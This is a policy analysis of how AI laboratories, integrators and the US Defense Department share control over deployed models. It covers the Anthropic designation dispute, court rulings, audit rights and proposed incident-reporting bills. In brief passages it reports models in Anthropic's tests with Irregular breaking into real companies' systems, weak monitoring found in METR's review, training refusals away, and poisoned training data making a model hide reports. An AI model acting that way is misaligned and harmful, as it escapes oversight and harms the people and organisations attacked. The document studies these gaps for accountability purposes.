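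A customer is most dependent on the laboratory when the model runs on the laboratory's own systems. The laboratory can add a filter overnight or block an account. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A laboratory that serves many customers may also notice a pattern of misuse that no single customer could see. But it sees only text, so it may not be able to tell whether a request to match names with addresses comes from a payroll clerk or a surveillance programme. The laboratory's control is also a risk to the customer. When Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026 because of an export order, users everywhere lost access to them, regardless of purpose.

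On a cloud company's classified network, the laboratory gives up most of this control. Anthropic's part ended once it had supplied Claude Gov to the Defense Department or a main contractor. The deployed copy did not change by itself, and Anthropic could not read the Department's prompts, alter the copy or shut it down. A monitor gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. To change how Claude behaved, Anthropic had to train a new version. The cloud providers and the Department tested each version, and the Department decided when to install it. The California court took most of this from an Anthropic executive's statement, which the government did not rebut.

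Only the Department and its hosts could therefore detect misuse directly. After an American airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part. The Intercept reported that Amodei did not know.

If the government runs the model on its own machines, it has all five powers in practice. It can retrain the model to refuse less, or keep using a version that the laboratory has withdrawn elsewhere. The laboratory keeps its rights under the licence and can decline to supply the next version, but it would first have to learn of a breach from someone inside the government. In August 2025, the Department published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI. Trope argues that the dispute with Anthropic soon showed that the Department's strategy was conflicted.

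A laboratory can train a model to refuse certain requests, and a copy on a classified network will refuse them too. This safeguard is crude, because the model cannot check what users tell it about their purpose, and anyone with the weights and enough skill can train the refusals away. But it may be the only technical limit the laboratory has left on a network it can neither see nor reach, so a contract's wording about refusal rates matters a great deal.

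### How usage limits get lost between firms

A usage limit, like any other duty, has to be passed down through each contract to reach the agency. Suppose the integrator accepts the laboratory's ban on profiling Americans but leaves it out of its own contract with the agency. An agency analyst who then builds such profiles breaks no promise the agency made. The laboratory may have a claim against the integrator, but it can act on that claim only if it learns what happened.

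The laboratory's ban is weak even if the integrator passes it on to the agency. Only the integrator has a contract with the agency, so it would have to accuse its own customer, using logs that the customer controls. A laboratory that wants a limit it can enforce needs the agency to sign it, or at least needs the integrator to be required to look for breaches and report them.

By January 2026, Anthropic's partners had accepted usage terms for the Department's work that were looser than the commercial ones. These terms permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The California court called the usage policy a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

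On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract through which the Department buys AI services. If an integrator has promised a laboratory to respect two limits and then promises the Department any lawful use, it will have to break one of those promises when the Department wants a use that the laboratory forbids. The integrator's easiest options are to press the laboratory to drop the limits or to switch to another laboratory.

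The clause leaves legal limits in place. But government lawyers initially decide what the law allows, often in secret, and those limits change whenever the law does.

### What the released OpenAI papers show

The amendment OpenAI signed on 27 February 2026 allows its engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in a region or field. The engineers are there to help government staff install and use the system.

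These OpenAI engineers may see more of how the military uses the model than anyone at Anthropic could, but that does not give OpenAI the power to supervise its use. An engineer with a security clearance may be unable to tell uncleared colleagues about a troubling use, and the clause The Intercept describes requires the engineers to assist but does not mention a right to object.

The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. It could let OpenAI monitor use, let the Department monitor OpenAI, or do something else. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but they do not include those companies' agreements for classified networks, which could contain one.

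OpenAI says that its signed agreement bars the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept reports that the agreement's wording allows any use the government considers legal. Both descriptions could be accurate if the agreement defines those restrictions by existing law. In that case OpenAI would have obtained a promise to obey the law, which is weaker than the fixed limits Anthropic wanted.

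The disputed phrase "minimal refusal rates" comes from a contract version labelled P00003. OpenAI calls this a draft whose wording it rejected, and the Department says the phrase is in no active contract with the company. Three facts reported by The Intercept count against this account:

- its records request asked only for final, signed documents;
- none of the documents it received bore a draft marking;
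- a separate paper shows both sides agreeing on 6 February to an expanded P00003.

The signed paper shows that a version of P00003 took effect, but not which wording it contained. The government's lawyer promised to supply the correct text but gave no date.

### Anthropic's two limits and the Department's deadline

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the internal portal. The Department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

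Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He was also concerned that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

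The two sides exchanged draft clauses by email from December 2025 until early March 2026, while they argued in public. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He said no supplier would have a veto over the Department, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

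On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Defense Department and some others. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the Department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with it. The Department formally made the designation on 3 March, under two laws. The next day Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here".

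Michael's memorandum gave several reasons:

- Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law.
- The company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation.
- It wanted an approval role in operational decisions. Michael later explained that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit.
- It had become hostile in the press.
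- One of its executives had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation.

The last reason shows how little a laboratory can learn when an integrator stands between it and the user. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts, so asking the integrator was one of its few ways to find out what had happened. The Department treated the question as a sign that Anthropic might cut off its software. Amodei had already told the Department that the company did not object to that use.

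### What the designation did to Palantir and other contractors

In early March the Department's chief information officer ordered its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and extended the ban to defence companies' contracts. Palantir therefore had to replace Claude in the Maven Smart System, but this did not happen at once. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that U.S. Central Command used Claude in the bombardment of Iran despite the ban, including to identify targets. The Department had the power to withdraw the model, but an integrator had built it into a system that commanders were relying on.

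The effects spread beyond military systems. An Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts or fears about staying with it. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). Technology trade groups told the California court that their members did not know what the rules required when Claude had helped produce part of a product they sold to the government.

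Some of this happened because Hegseth's order was so broad. A contractor that used Claude only to answer civilian customers' questions would have broken it. The government later conceded that no statute allowed him to forbid such use, but by then contractors had spent weeks deciding whether to comply.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress gave the federal appeals court in Washington sole authority over designations under one of the laws. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the California court suspended the measures challenged there on 26 March; on 8 April, the Washington court declined to suspend the other designation, reasoning that judicial interference in military supply during a conflict was a more serious concern than a company's financial loss. The two courts also reached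 opposite results in their final rulings.

| Question | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which law applied? | A 2010 provision on sabotage by an "adversary" | A 2018 law on manipulation by "any person" |
| Can openly enforcing a usage limit make a firm a supply-chain risk? | No, the law is aimed at covert acts | Yes, whatever the firm's motive |
| Did the Department punish Anthropic for its opinions? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
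| Could the Department skip milder measures? | No, it never showed that it had considered any | Yes, it could choose a clean break |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion upheld by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's account had changed. On 17 March, Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A second declaration a week later covered only the risk from future updates. Department rules also require a risk assessment by the official in charge of intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, had written it.

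The Department also argued in the California court that ordinary purchasing powers could not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin replied that existing rules already restrict the use of subcontractors. Contractors generally may not give a subcontract above $45,000 to a firm that the government has suspended or barred, although off-the-shelf commercial products are exempt. The exemption could matter for AI because laboratories sell many of their models as commercial products.

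The Washington majority based its decision on updates to Claude. Anthropic said it had no remote switch in deployed copies, but the judges answered that the company still shapes Claude each time it trains a new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". They read "manipulate" to mean skilful control of any kind, so Anthropic's motives did not matter to the test. They also accepted that Hegseth need not examine how each prime contractor used Claude. A buyer that cannot see far down its supply chain has a practical reason to ban a product outright.

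Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", show that Congress meant deceptive and hostile acts. She warned that any firm that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, similarly objects that the majority's definition could cover a supplier that openly enforces an ordinary licence term.

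The two courts were applying different laws, so their interpretations do not conflict. The Washington majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older one. The courts disagree about why the Department acted. Lin drew partly on the President's and Hegseth's angry public posts, while the Washington judges concentrated on the refusal of the contract term. The refusal alone may have been enough to end Anthropic's military work, and the public criticism may have made the punishment harsher.

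### The position in December 2026

The designation under the 2018 law remains in force, so the Department can keep Claude out of its information systems, including those its contractors supply. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the California ruling blocks the President's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on all dealings with Anthropic. So a contractor can apparently use Claude for unrelated work, but not in what it provides for the Department's systems.

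Military and civilian work may be hard to separate inside a firm whose engineers write code for both with the same tools. Lawyers at Blank Rome have advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Department's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November. The government has also appealed against the California court's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

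### Why the Department should not need a supplier's permission

Governments, unlike software suppliers, answer to voters, legislatures and courts for their use of force. If every supplier set its own conditions, a commander using several models would have to remember which company allowed which operation. Having to phone a company for an exception during an attack would be worse. Heidy Khlaaf, who criticised the laboratories' role in forecasting their own risks, partly agrees. She told The Intercept that it was worrying for private corporations to make decisions in warfare that are the obligations of states.

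Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. Thayer holds that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a system that a mission depends on.

The Department has a weaker case on altering software in use, at least for Claude Gov, because Anthropic could not reach the deployed copy. Updates are a more serious worry. The Department will want new versions, because an unchanged model soon falls behind its rivals, but it cannot read a model's weights to find out what the laboratory has trained it to do. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk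 Label*. Testing helps, but could miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions.

But the same is true of every laboratory's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other. A general remedy would be to test every new version, keep the old one running until the new one passes, and have a second supplier ready. The Department already controlled when new versions of Claude went live. Michael acknowledged the need for a second supplier in May, when he said the Department would "never again" depend on one model, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

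### Why a developer wants limits on uses it cannot see

People will ask an AI firm to answer for what its model does in war, as Bloomberg News asked Amodei. It is hard to justify holding a firm responsible for uses it can neither see nor refuse. The mildest form of control it could ask for is a limit agreed in advance, under which it declines to sell its product for certain purposes but takes no part in any particular operation. Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations or tried to restrict its technology case by case.

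Developers also know things about a model that the buyer does not. Anthropic is well placed to judge how often Claude makes mistakes, so its limit on autonomous weapons has a technical basis and could loosen as the models improve. Its limit on surveillance rests partly on the worry that Claude would collect too much, but mostly on a view that the law is out of date. That is a question for Congress more than for a supplier, although a supplier may reasonably refuse to take part until Congress answers it.

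Both sides accepted that the Department can buy a model without the limits and that Anthropic can decline to sell one, which removes much of the disagreement. They still dispute whether the government may also exclude a firm from other companies' military work because it refused. If it may, only a laboratory that can afford to lose that business will keep its limits, and the rest will accept "any lawful use" regardless of what they believe about their models.

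A laboratory that accepts the clause has good reason to ask in return for a written statement that the Department is responsible for how it uses the model and for any safeguards it orders the laboratory to remove. The laboratory could also ask for a government inspector to read the logs and send it a general account of how the model is failing. It would then learn what it needs to improve the model without seeing any operation or having a veto.

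### Claude Mythos Preview and a vendor's environment

Even when a laboratory chooses its users carefully, another firm may determine who can use its model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive cybersecurity. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use the model. Later that month, a news outlet reported that outsiders had gained access to the model through the environment of one of Anthropic's vendors.

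This failure concerned the power to admit users. Even perfect protection of the model's weights would not have prevented it, because people can run a model without having a copy of its weights. When a laboratory approves an organisation, the organisation's own staff usually decide who receives accounts and when to close them, so the wrong people can be using the model even when the laboratory's list of approved organisations is entirely correct.

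Prompts that arrive through an approved vendor look legitimate. The laboratory may be able to read them, but it can't recognise that something is wrong unless it knows what work the vendor is supposed to be doing. The vendor knows this but may never look at the prompts. If it doesn't look, and its contract required it to check its users, it has neglected that duty. If the contract didn't say who should check, each firm may have assumed the other was doing it.

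Several ordinary controls would narrow the gap. The laboratory could issue accounts to named people instead of a whole firm and have each account expire when the task ends. The vendor could be required to report every staff departure the same day. Someone at the laboratory could compare each account's activity with the work the vendor was hired to do.

The harm from such a lapse depends on where the model runs. A laboratory that serves the model directly can cut off the vendor as soon as it learns of the problem, but if the model runs on a classified network, the laboratory would have to ask the agency or the cloud company to act.

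## Audit and reporting rights below the prime contractor

A buyer must learn of a vendor's carelessness before it can drop the vendor, and the vendor may not volunteer the information. An audit right is a legal or contractual power to inspect a firm's records, systems or premises. The US government has many such rights over its suppliers, but most concern money or the protection of secrets. Several don't extend far enough down the chain of subcontractors to reach the firm where a fault in an AI system might lie.

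### Four kinds of audit

People use "audit" for four different activities. Suppose the search tool from the earlier example starts showing analysts reports they are not cleared to read. A cost audit would check whether the integrator worked the hours it billed. A security audit would check whether the cloud host controls who can log in to its servers. The firms could pass both audits while the leak continued. A test of the model could reproduce the leak and, if the firms had kept their logs, an investigation could trace how it began.

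| Kind of audit | Who normally holds the right | What it reaches | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking costs | Contracting officials, Defense Department auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Invoices, timesheets, price calculations | Usually at the first fixed-price commercial subcontract |
| Checking security compliance | The Department or an approved outside assessor; a security agency for classified work | Systems and premises that hold protected government information | At the first firm that holds none |
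| Testing a model | Nobody by default; whoever the contract names | The model's behaviour, and its training records if the contract covers them | At the firms that agreed to it |
| Investigating an incident | The Department, after a reported cyber incident | Logs, copies of disks, affected machines | At the first firm whose contract lacks the reporting clause |

An inspector general can demand documents from subcontractors further down the chain than the table suggests, because a subpoena does not depend on a contract. But inspectors general mostly act once they suspect a problem.

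### Where cost audits stop

The standard audit clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (52.215-2) goes into most negotiated contracts above $350,000. If the contractor's pay depends on its costs or hours, officials may examine any records that bear on its claimed costs and visit the plants where it does the work. If the contractor had to certify its cost data, they may also examine the calculations behind its price. GAO, which works for Congress, may examine records directly related to the contract and interview employees about them. These rights generally last until three years after the final payment.

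The contractor has to repeat the clause in a subcontract only if the subcontract is above the same threshold and meets another condition, such as reimbursing costs, paying by the hour or requiring certified cost data. Suppose the integrator bills the agency for its costs, pays the testing firm by the hour and pays the laboratory a fixed licence fee. Government auditors can examine the testing firm's records, but normally not the laboratory's. Because the laboratory has no clause to pass on, they can't examine the cloud host's records either, even if the host charges the laboratory by the hour.

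Contracts for commercial purchases that are exempt from certified cost data omit the clause. The usual commercial terms keep GAO's right to examine the contractor's own records, but do not require the contractor to pass that right down to its suppliers. A laboratory that sells its model as a commercial product therefore avoids most cost audits. This makes financial sense, since a customer paying a fixed price has little reason to count the supplier's hours, but it means the government rarely uses its oldest and best-staffed form of inspection on AI companies.

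Even where GAO's right applies, it would be of limited use for safety, because the clause does not require a firm to create records it would not ordinarily keep. A laboratory that did not write down how it tested a model would have no record of those tests to hand over.

Under other transaction agreements, which lie outside the Regulation, GAO's access comes from a separate statute. A prototype agreement that provides for more than $5 million in payments must let GAO examine the records of any party, and of "any entity that participates in the performance of the agreement". On paper this reaches further down than the ordinary clause, because it covers a second-tier cloud host as readily as the prime contractor. The statute then takes much of it back:

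- A firm is exempt if it has had no other agreement giving a government body audit access in the previous year.
- If a firm's only recent government agreements were other transactions or similar research agreements, GAO may see only the types of record that those agreements opened to inspection.
- A senior procurement official can waive the requirement in the public interest, after notifying Congress.

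The exemption protects newcomers, the firms these agreements are meant to attract and the ones the government knows least about. As with the reporting thresholds, it is unclear whether the $5 million threshold applies to an agreement's ceiling or to the money committed. The ceiling of OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement is far above $5 million, but its listed value is below that, so GAO's right may depend on which figure counts. The right belongs to GAO, and the agency that bought the prototype has only the access it negotiated for itself.

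### The 72-hour rule and security certification

A Defense Department clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it. It covers incidents that affect certain unclassified but sensitive defence information, a system holding that information, or a contractor's ability to provide support the Department has designated as critical. The contractor must look for signs of what the intruders reached, keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days, and give the Department access for a forensic analysis if it asks.

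This rule deals with the lack of privity better than most. The clause goes into every subcontract, including commercial ones, that involves the protected information or the critical support. A subcontractor reports directly to the Department and gives the firm above it only the report number. The cloud host in the example could therefore report a break-in to the government without revealing the details to the laboratory, a customer it may fear losing.

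The clause also requires firms to follow a federal security standard with 110 requirements. For years the Department mostly relied on their word that they did. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) adds checks at three levels:

| Level | For firms handling | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | The firm itself, every year |
| 2 | More sensitive unclassified information | The firm itself or an accredited outside assessor, every three years |
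| 3 | The same, on the most sensitive programmes | The Department, after an outside assessment at Level 2 |

A senior official of the firm must also affirm every year that it still complies. The Department is introducing the programme in phases, and Phase 1, which began on 10 November 2025, relied mainly on self-assessments. Under the rule's timetable, Phase 2 began a year later, and new contracts that involve the more sensitive information can now require a certificate from an outside assessor before award.

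The requirements apply at every tier where a subcontractor handles the information. If the prime contractor needs an outside certificate at Level 2, so does a subcontractor that handles the same kind of information. The prime contractor must check this but cannot look up a subcontractor's result in the Department's database. It has to ask the subcontractor, which may show it a certificate that has since lapsed.

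Both rules exempt purchases made up solely of off-the-shelf products, which might include an unmodified commercial model but not a special version such as Claude Gov. CMMC does not apply to classified networks, where the security agencies inspect under the industrial security rules. An other transaction agreement contains either requirement only if the negotiators include it.

### How the False Claims Act punishes a false certificate

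The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 per claim, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A claim can be false because of a statement that supports the invoice, such as a security score, if the statement mattered to the government's decision to pay. The Act also covers anyone who causes a false claim, so a subcontractor that gives the prime contractor a false score can be liable to the government even if the two have no contract.

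In March 2025 the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle such a case, and it accepted the Justice Department's account of the facts. In that account, MORSECORP reported a security score of 104 in January 2021, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142, but it did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. It had also used an outside company to host its email without making sure that the host met the required standard, a failure one tier down that the customer could not have seen.

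Both this case and the USIS case began with a whistleblower. The Act pays whistleblowers a share of the money recovered, which gives employees at any tier a reason to come forward. This partly makes up for the government's inability to inspect every firm.

But the False Claims Act penalizes false claims, not poor security itself. If MORSECORP had initially reported its security score of −142, it might have lost work, but it would not have owed triple damages for a false score. Likewise, a laboratory that has never had to state how it tested a model has made no false claim about that testing for the Act to penalize.

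### What the existing tools leave out

Suppose someone corrupts the laboratory's training data a year before the agency buys the search tool, so that the model hides certain reports. A cost audit would find nothing wrong with the licence fee. CMMC assessors would check systems that hold the government's information, but the training computers held none at the time, so the 72-hour rule would probably not apply to the tampering either. The agency could test the finished model, but only for faults it thought to look for. No standard clause would give it the laboratory's training records, its internal safety tests or the list of people who could change the data.

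The break-ins during Anthropic's tests with Irregular fall into the same gap. If they had happened on a defence contract, the 72-hour rule would probably not have required anyone to tell the government that a model it used had attacked real companies, because the models entered other organisations' systems and no defence information was involved.

According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the 2026 defence act told the Department to set up a team by June 2026 to assess AI models. By June 2027 the Department must also have an assessment framework that includes performance standards and testing procedures. The framework could give officials a consistent way to test what they buy, but it does not oblige suppliers to open their records, so contracts would still have to provide that access.

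### When a right to look achieves little

Formal access is of little use if the supplier leaves things out and the customer cannot tell. In 2022 a review by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Department's link to technology startups, found that vendors were leaving out basic details and that officials lacked the means to check. A stronger audit clause would have helped with the omissions, but the Department would still have needed staff, tools and time to do the checking.

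The situation may have worsened since then. Toh and Ayoub doubt that the Department has the data it needs to check and monitor proprietary systems. They also report that the Department has sharply cut back its department-wide work on testing major weapons systems and assessing the risk of harm to civilians.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is evidence of how much depends on what a reviewer can see. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims the developer did not intend. METR thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

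METR had seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the published report, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An agency that relied on the published report would therefore have overestimated a safeguard it might be counting on. This could happen even if every statement in the report were true, so the False Claims Act would be a poor remedy.

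This is one review of one company, and Anthropic deserves some credit for letting an outsider see material that made it look worse. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so even a contract that gave an auditor full access to the results would leave the auditor unsure. An agency buying through an integrator would be in a weaker position than METR, since it would typically get the laboratory's own summary, passed on by a firm that wants to make the sale.

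### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

The October 2026 bill on large AI contractors comes from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand. According to Vincent, their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would give the Secretary of Defense 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies whose AI deals reach the $100 million threshold. They would have to disclose:

- their security policies and practices for their models;
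- who has access to the model weights and to training;
- any unauthorised access to models or data, and any theft or sabotage;
- cases in which a model evaded safeguards, acted without prompting or behaved in other worrying ways.

Companies would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. They would have to report serious vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the issue is material. At least every 90 days, they would certify that what they had told the Department was still accurate and complete.

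The certification may be the most useful part, because it would require laboratories to formally report facts to the government that they can now keep to themselves, with legal consequences for knowingly false statements. The deadlines would help less than they appear to, because they run only from when a company discovers something. Anthropic did not discover its January 2026 break-in until August, so a 72-hour rule would not have made that report any earlier. Companies that look less carefully would also have less to report, because they would discover fewer problems.

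The bill also seems to apply only to companies that deal directly with the Department. Anthropic had no such deal in the spring of 2025, although the Department was already using Claude through Palantir and Amazon. A small testing firm with access to an unreleased model would presumably fall below the $100 million threshold even if it dealt with the Department directly.

Gillibrand had already introduced a broader bill of her own, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). It would apply through a contract clause, with no minimum contract value. Its deadlines are similar, but the seven-day period would also start when a company discovers behaviour that "a reasonable person would deem likely to be material". This would make it harder for a company to delay reporting than a test based on its own conclusion. The bill's list of incidents includes poisoned training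 data and altered safety filters, which existing audits miss.

The reporting duty in this bill falls on whoever "develops or provides" a frontier model to the Department under an AI contract. A laboratory that supplies an integrator could argue that the integrator provides the model. The bill also does not clearly cover firms that host, test or adapt the model. A sentence requiring the reporting clause in subcontracts would settle the matter.

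### A reporting programme open to every tier

Of the drafts, the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a set of proposals for the annual defence bill, reaches furthest down the contracting chain. It includes a programme for recording and fixing AI incidents in the Department, with a protected disclosure process that would be open to service members, civilian staff, contractors and "subcontractors at any tier".

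Incidents would include cases where an AI system caused unintended harm, operated outside its approved limits or performed materially worse in realistic conditions. A near miss would also count if the system could foreseeably have caused significant harm. The leak from the search tool would qualify even if nobody had broken into a system, whereas the 72-hour rule focuses on attacks and compromised systems. For some incidents, the Department would have to confirm that a fix was in place before using the system again.

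*New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, notes that no federal programme now monitors AI incidents comprehensively and that the draft proposal is unclear about who would have to report. If reporting is optional for subcontractors, each firm that knows of a fault can still wait for another to report it, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

The draft gives little protection to those who do report. It says that the Department may not punish a person "on the basis of that report alone", and Wiley points out that this is less security than contractors may hope for. An official who wanted to drop a troublesome firm could cite a late delivery as well as the report. Subcontractors are even less protected, because the wording appears to restrain only the Department. The host in the example has more to fear from the laboratory that pays it, and the clause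 would not stop the laboratory from taking its business elsewhere.

The same draft aims to get new models onto the Department's shared AI platforms within 30 days of their public release. It calls for security testing, and 30 days may be enough to test for known weaknesses, but that leaves little time for an outside examination of how a laboratory trained and monitored the model. METR's review of a claim about July, for example, did not appear until 20 October.

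Other proposals would require less, or something different. An amendment that Representative Ronny Jackson offered in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would have the Department advise AI contractors on vetting, access controls and monitoring, but expressly leaves them free to ignore the advice. Representative Janelle Bynum offered another amendment with the same title, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would make an AI "functional bill of materials" a condition of defence contracts. A bill of materials is ordinarily a list of components, so an agency could at least use it to see which firms' work is in a system.

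### The White House Accord's auditors

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

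Because the commitments apply to companies rather than contracts, an auditor could examine a laboratory whether it was a prime contractor or several tiers down, which the procurement tools mostly don't allow. But four of the eight companies with agreements for the Department's classified networks are missing from the list: Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection. Three of them rent out computing on a large scale, so the auditors might never examine the company that hosts the copy of the model.

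The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies are to choose their auditors before they know the minimum standards. The standards are for internal controls, meaning a company's own procedures, so the auditors may spend more time on those procedures than on what the models do.

### Legal status in December 2026

None of these measures is binding yet. The House committee approved its defence bill in June, and MeriTalk lists the incident programme among the bill's technology provisions. The full House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still a bill when printed on 8 December.

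| Measure | Could it reach a subcontractor? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Apparently not, unless it also has a large deal of its own | Proposed |
| Gillibrand's own bill | Unclear for a laboratory that supplies an integrator | Referred to committee on 2 June 2026 |
| Incident programme | Yes, at any tier | Proposed in the House defence bill |
| Outside auditors under the Accord | Yes, if it is one of the six companies | Voluntary, due by 31 December 2026 |

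The Banks–Gillibrand reporting rule could also become law as part of the defence bill. Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes it as legislation that Banks worked on in that bill. Companies have already accepted the Accord's commitments, but a company that missed the deadline would not be breaking the law, and the government's main response would be to buy from someone else.

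### Trade secrets and classified information

A laboratory's training methods are among its most valuable assets, and it has good reason not to show them to an integrator or a cloud company that builds competing models, as Google, Microsoft and Amazon do. Reporting directly to the government, as under the 72-hour rule, avoids much of this problem. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to leak trade secrets, and both Gillibrand's bill and the House draft call for procedures to protect what firms submit. The risk of a leak is greater when the government hires a contractor to read the reports, because the contractor may also work for a rival.

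Wiley warns that broad reporting duties could make AI firms more hesitant to share unfinished models with the government. That would be a real loss, since early access gives officials time to prepare for new capabilities. Firms would have less reason to hold back if the duty also covered models they don't share, because they couldn't avoid reporting a model by withholding it. The Banks–Gillibrand bill moves toward this approach by attaching duties to the company once it has a large enough deal.

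Classification is harder to work around. METR could read Anthropic's withheld examples because Anthropic owned them, but it would need clearances and the Department's consent to read what analysts type on a classified network. A government inspector could read that material, but probably few people both hold a clearance and can assess a frontier model. An agency could have uncleared specialists test the model before deployment and cleared staff examine its logs afterwards. The cleared staff would need to tell the specialists what kinds of failure they were finding so that the specialists could improve the tests.

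### A target for spies

A full record of who can access the weights at every large AI contractor would help a foreign intelligence service identify people to bribe or threaten, and the 90-day certifications would keep that record up to date. The incident reports would also list weaknesses, some of them not yet fixed.

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people.

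This is a strong argument against one large database but a weaker one against the duty to keep a record, since each laboratory already needs to know who has access to its weights. It could keep the names on its own premises, where a cleared inspector could read them, and send the Department only the number of people in each role and any changes that look unusual. Security would then depend on the laboratory's own systems, but a thief who got into those might be able to take the weights themselves. However, the government could not easily notice if the same contractor's employee had access at three laboratories. For the small group who can copy weights, being able to check for this may be worth the risk of a central list.

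### Auditors paid by the firms they audit

Under the Accord, the companies will hire their own auditors. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be less thorough. Similarly, under CMMC the contractor chooses and pays an accredited assessor, and Microsoft paid Kratos to check the cloud security arrangements that included its digital escorts.

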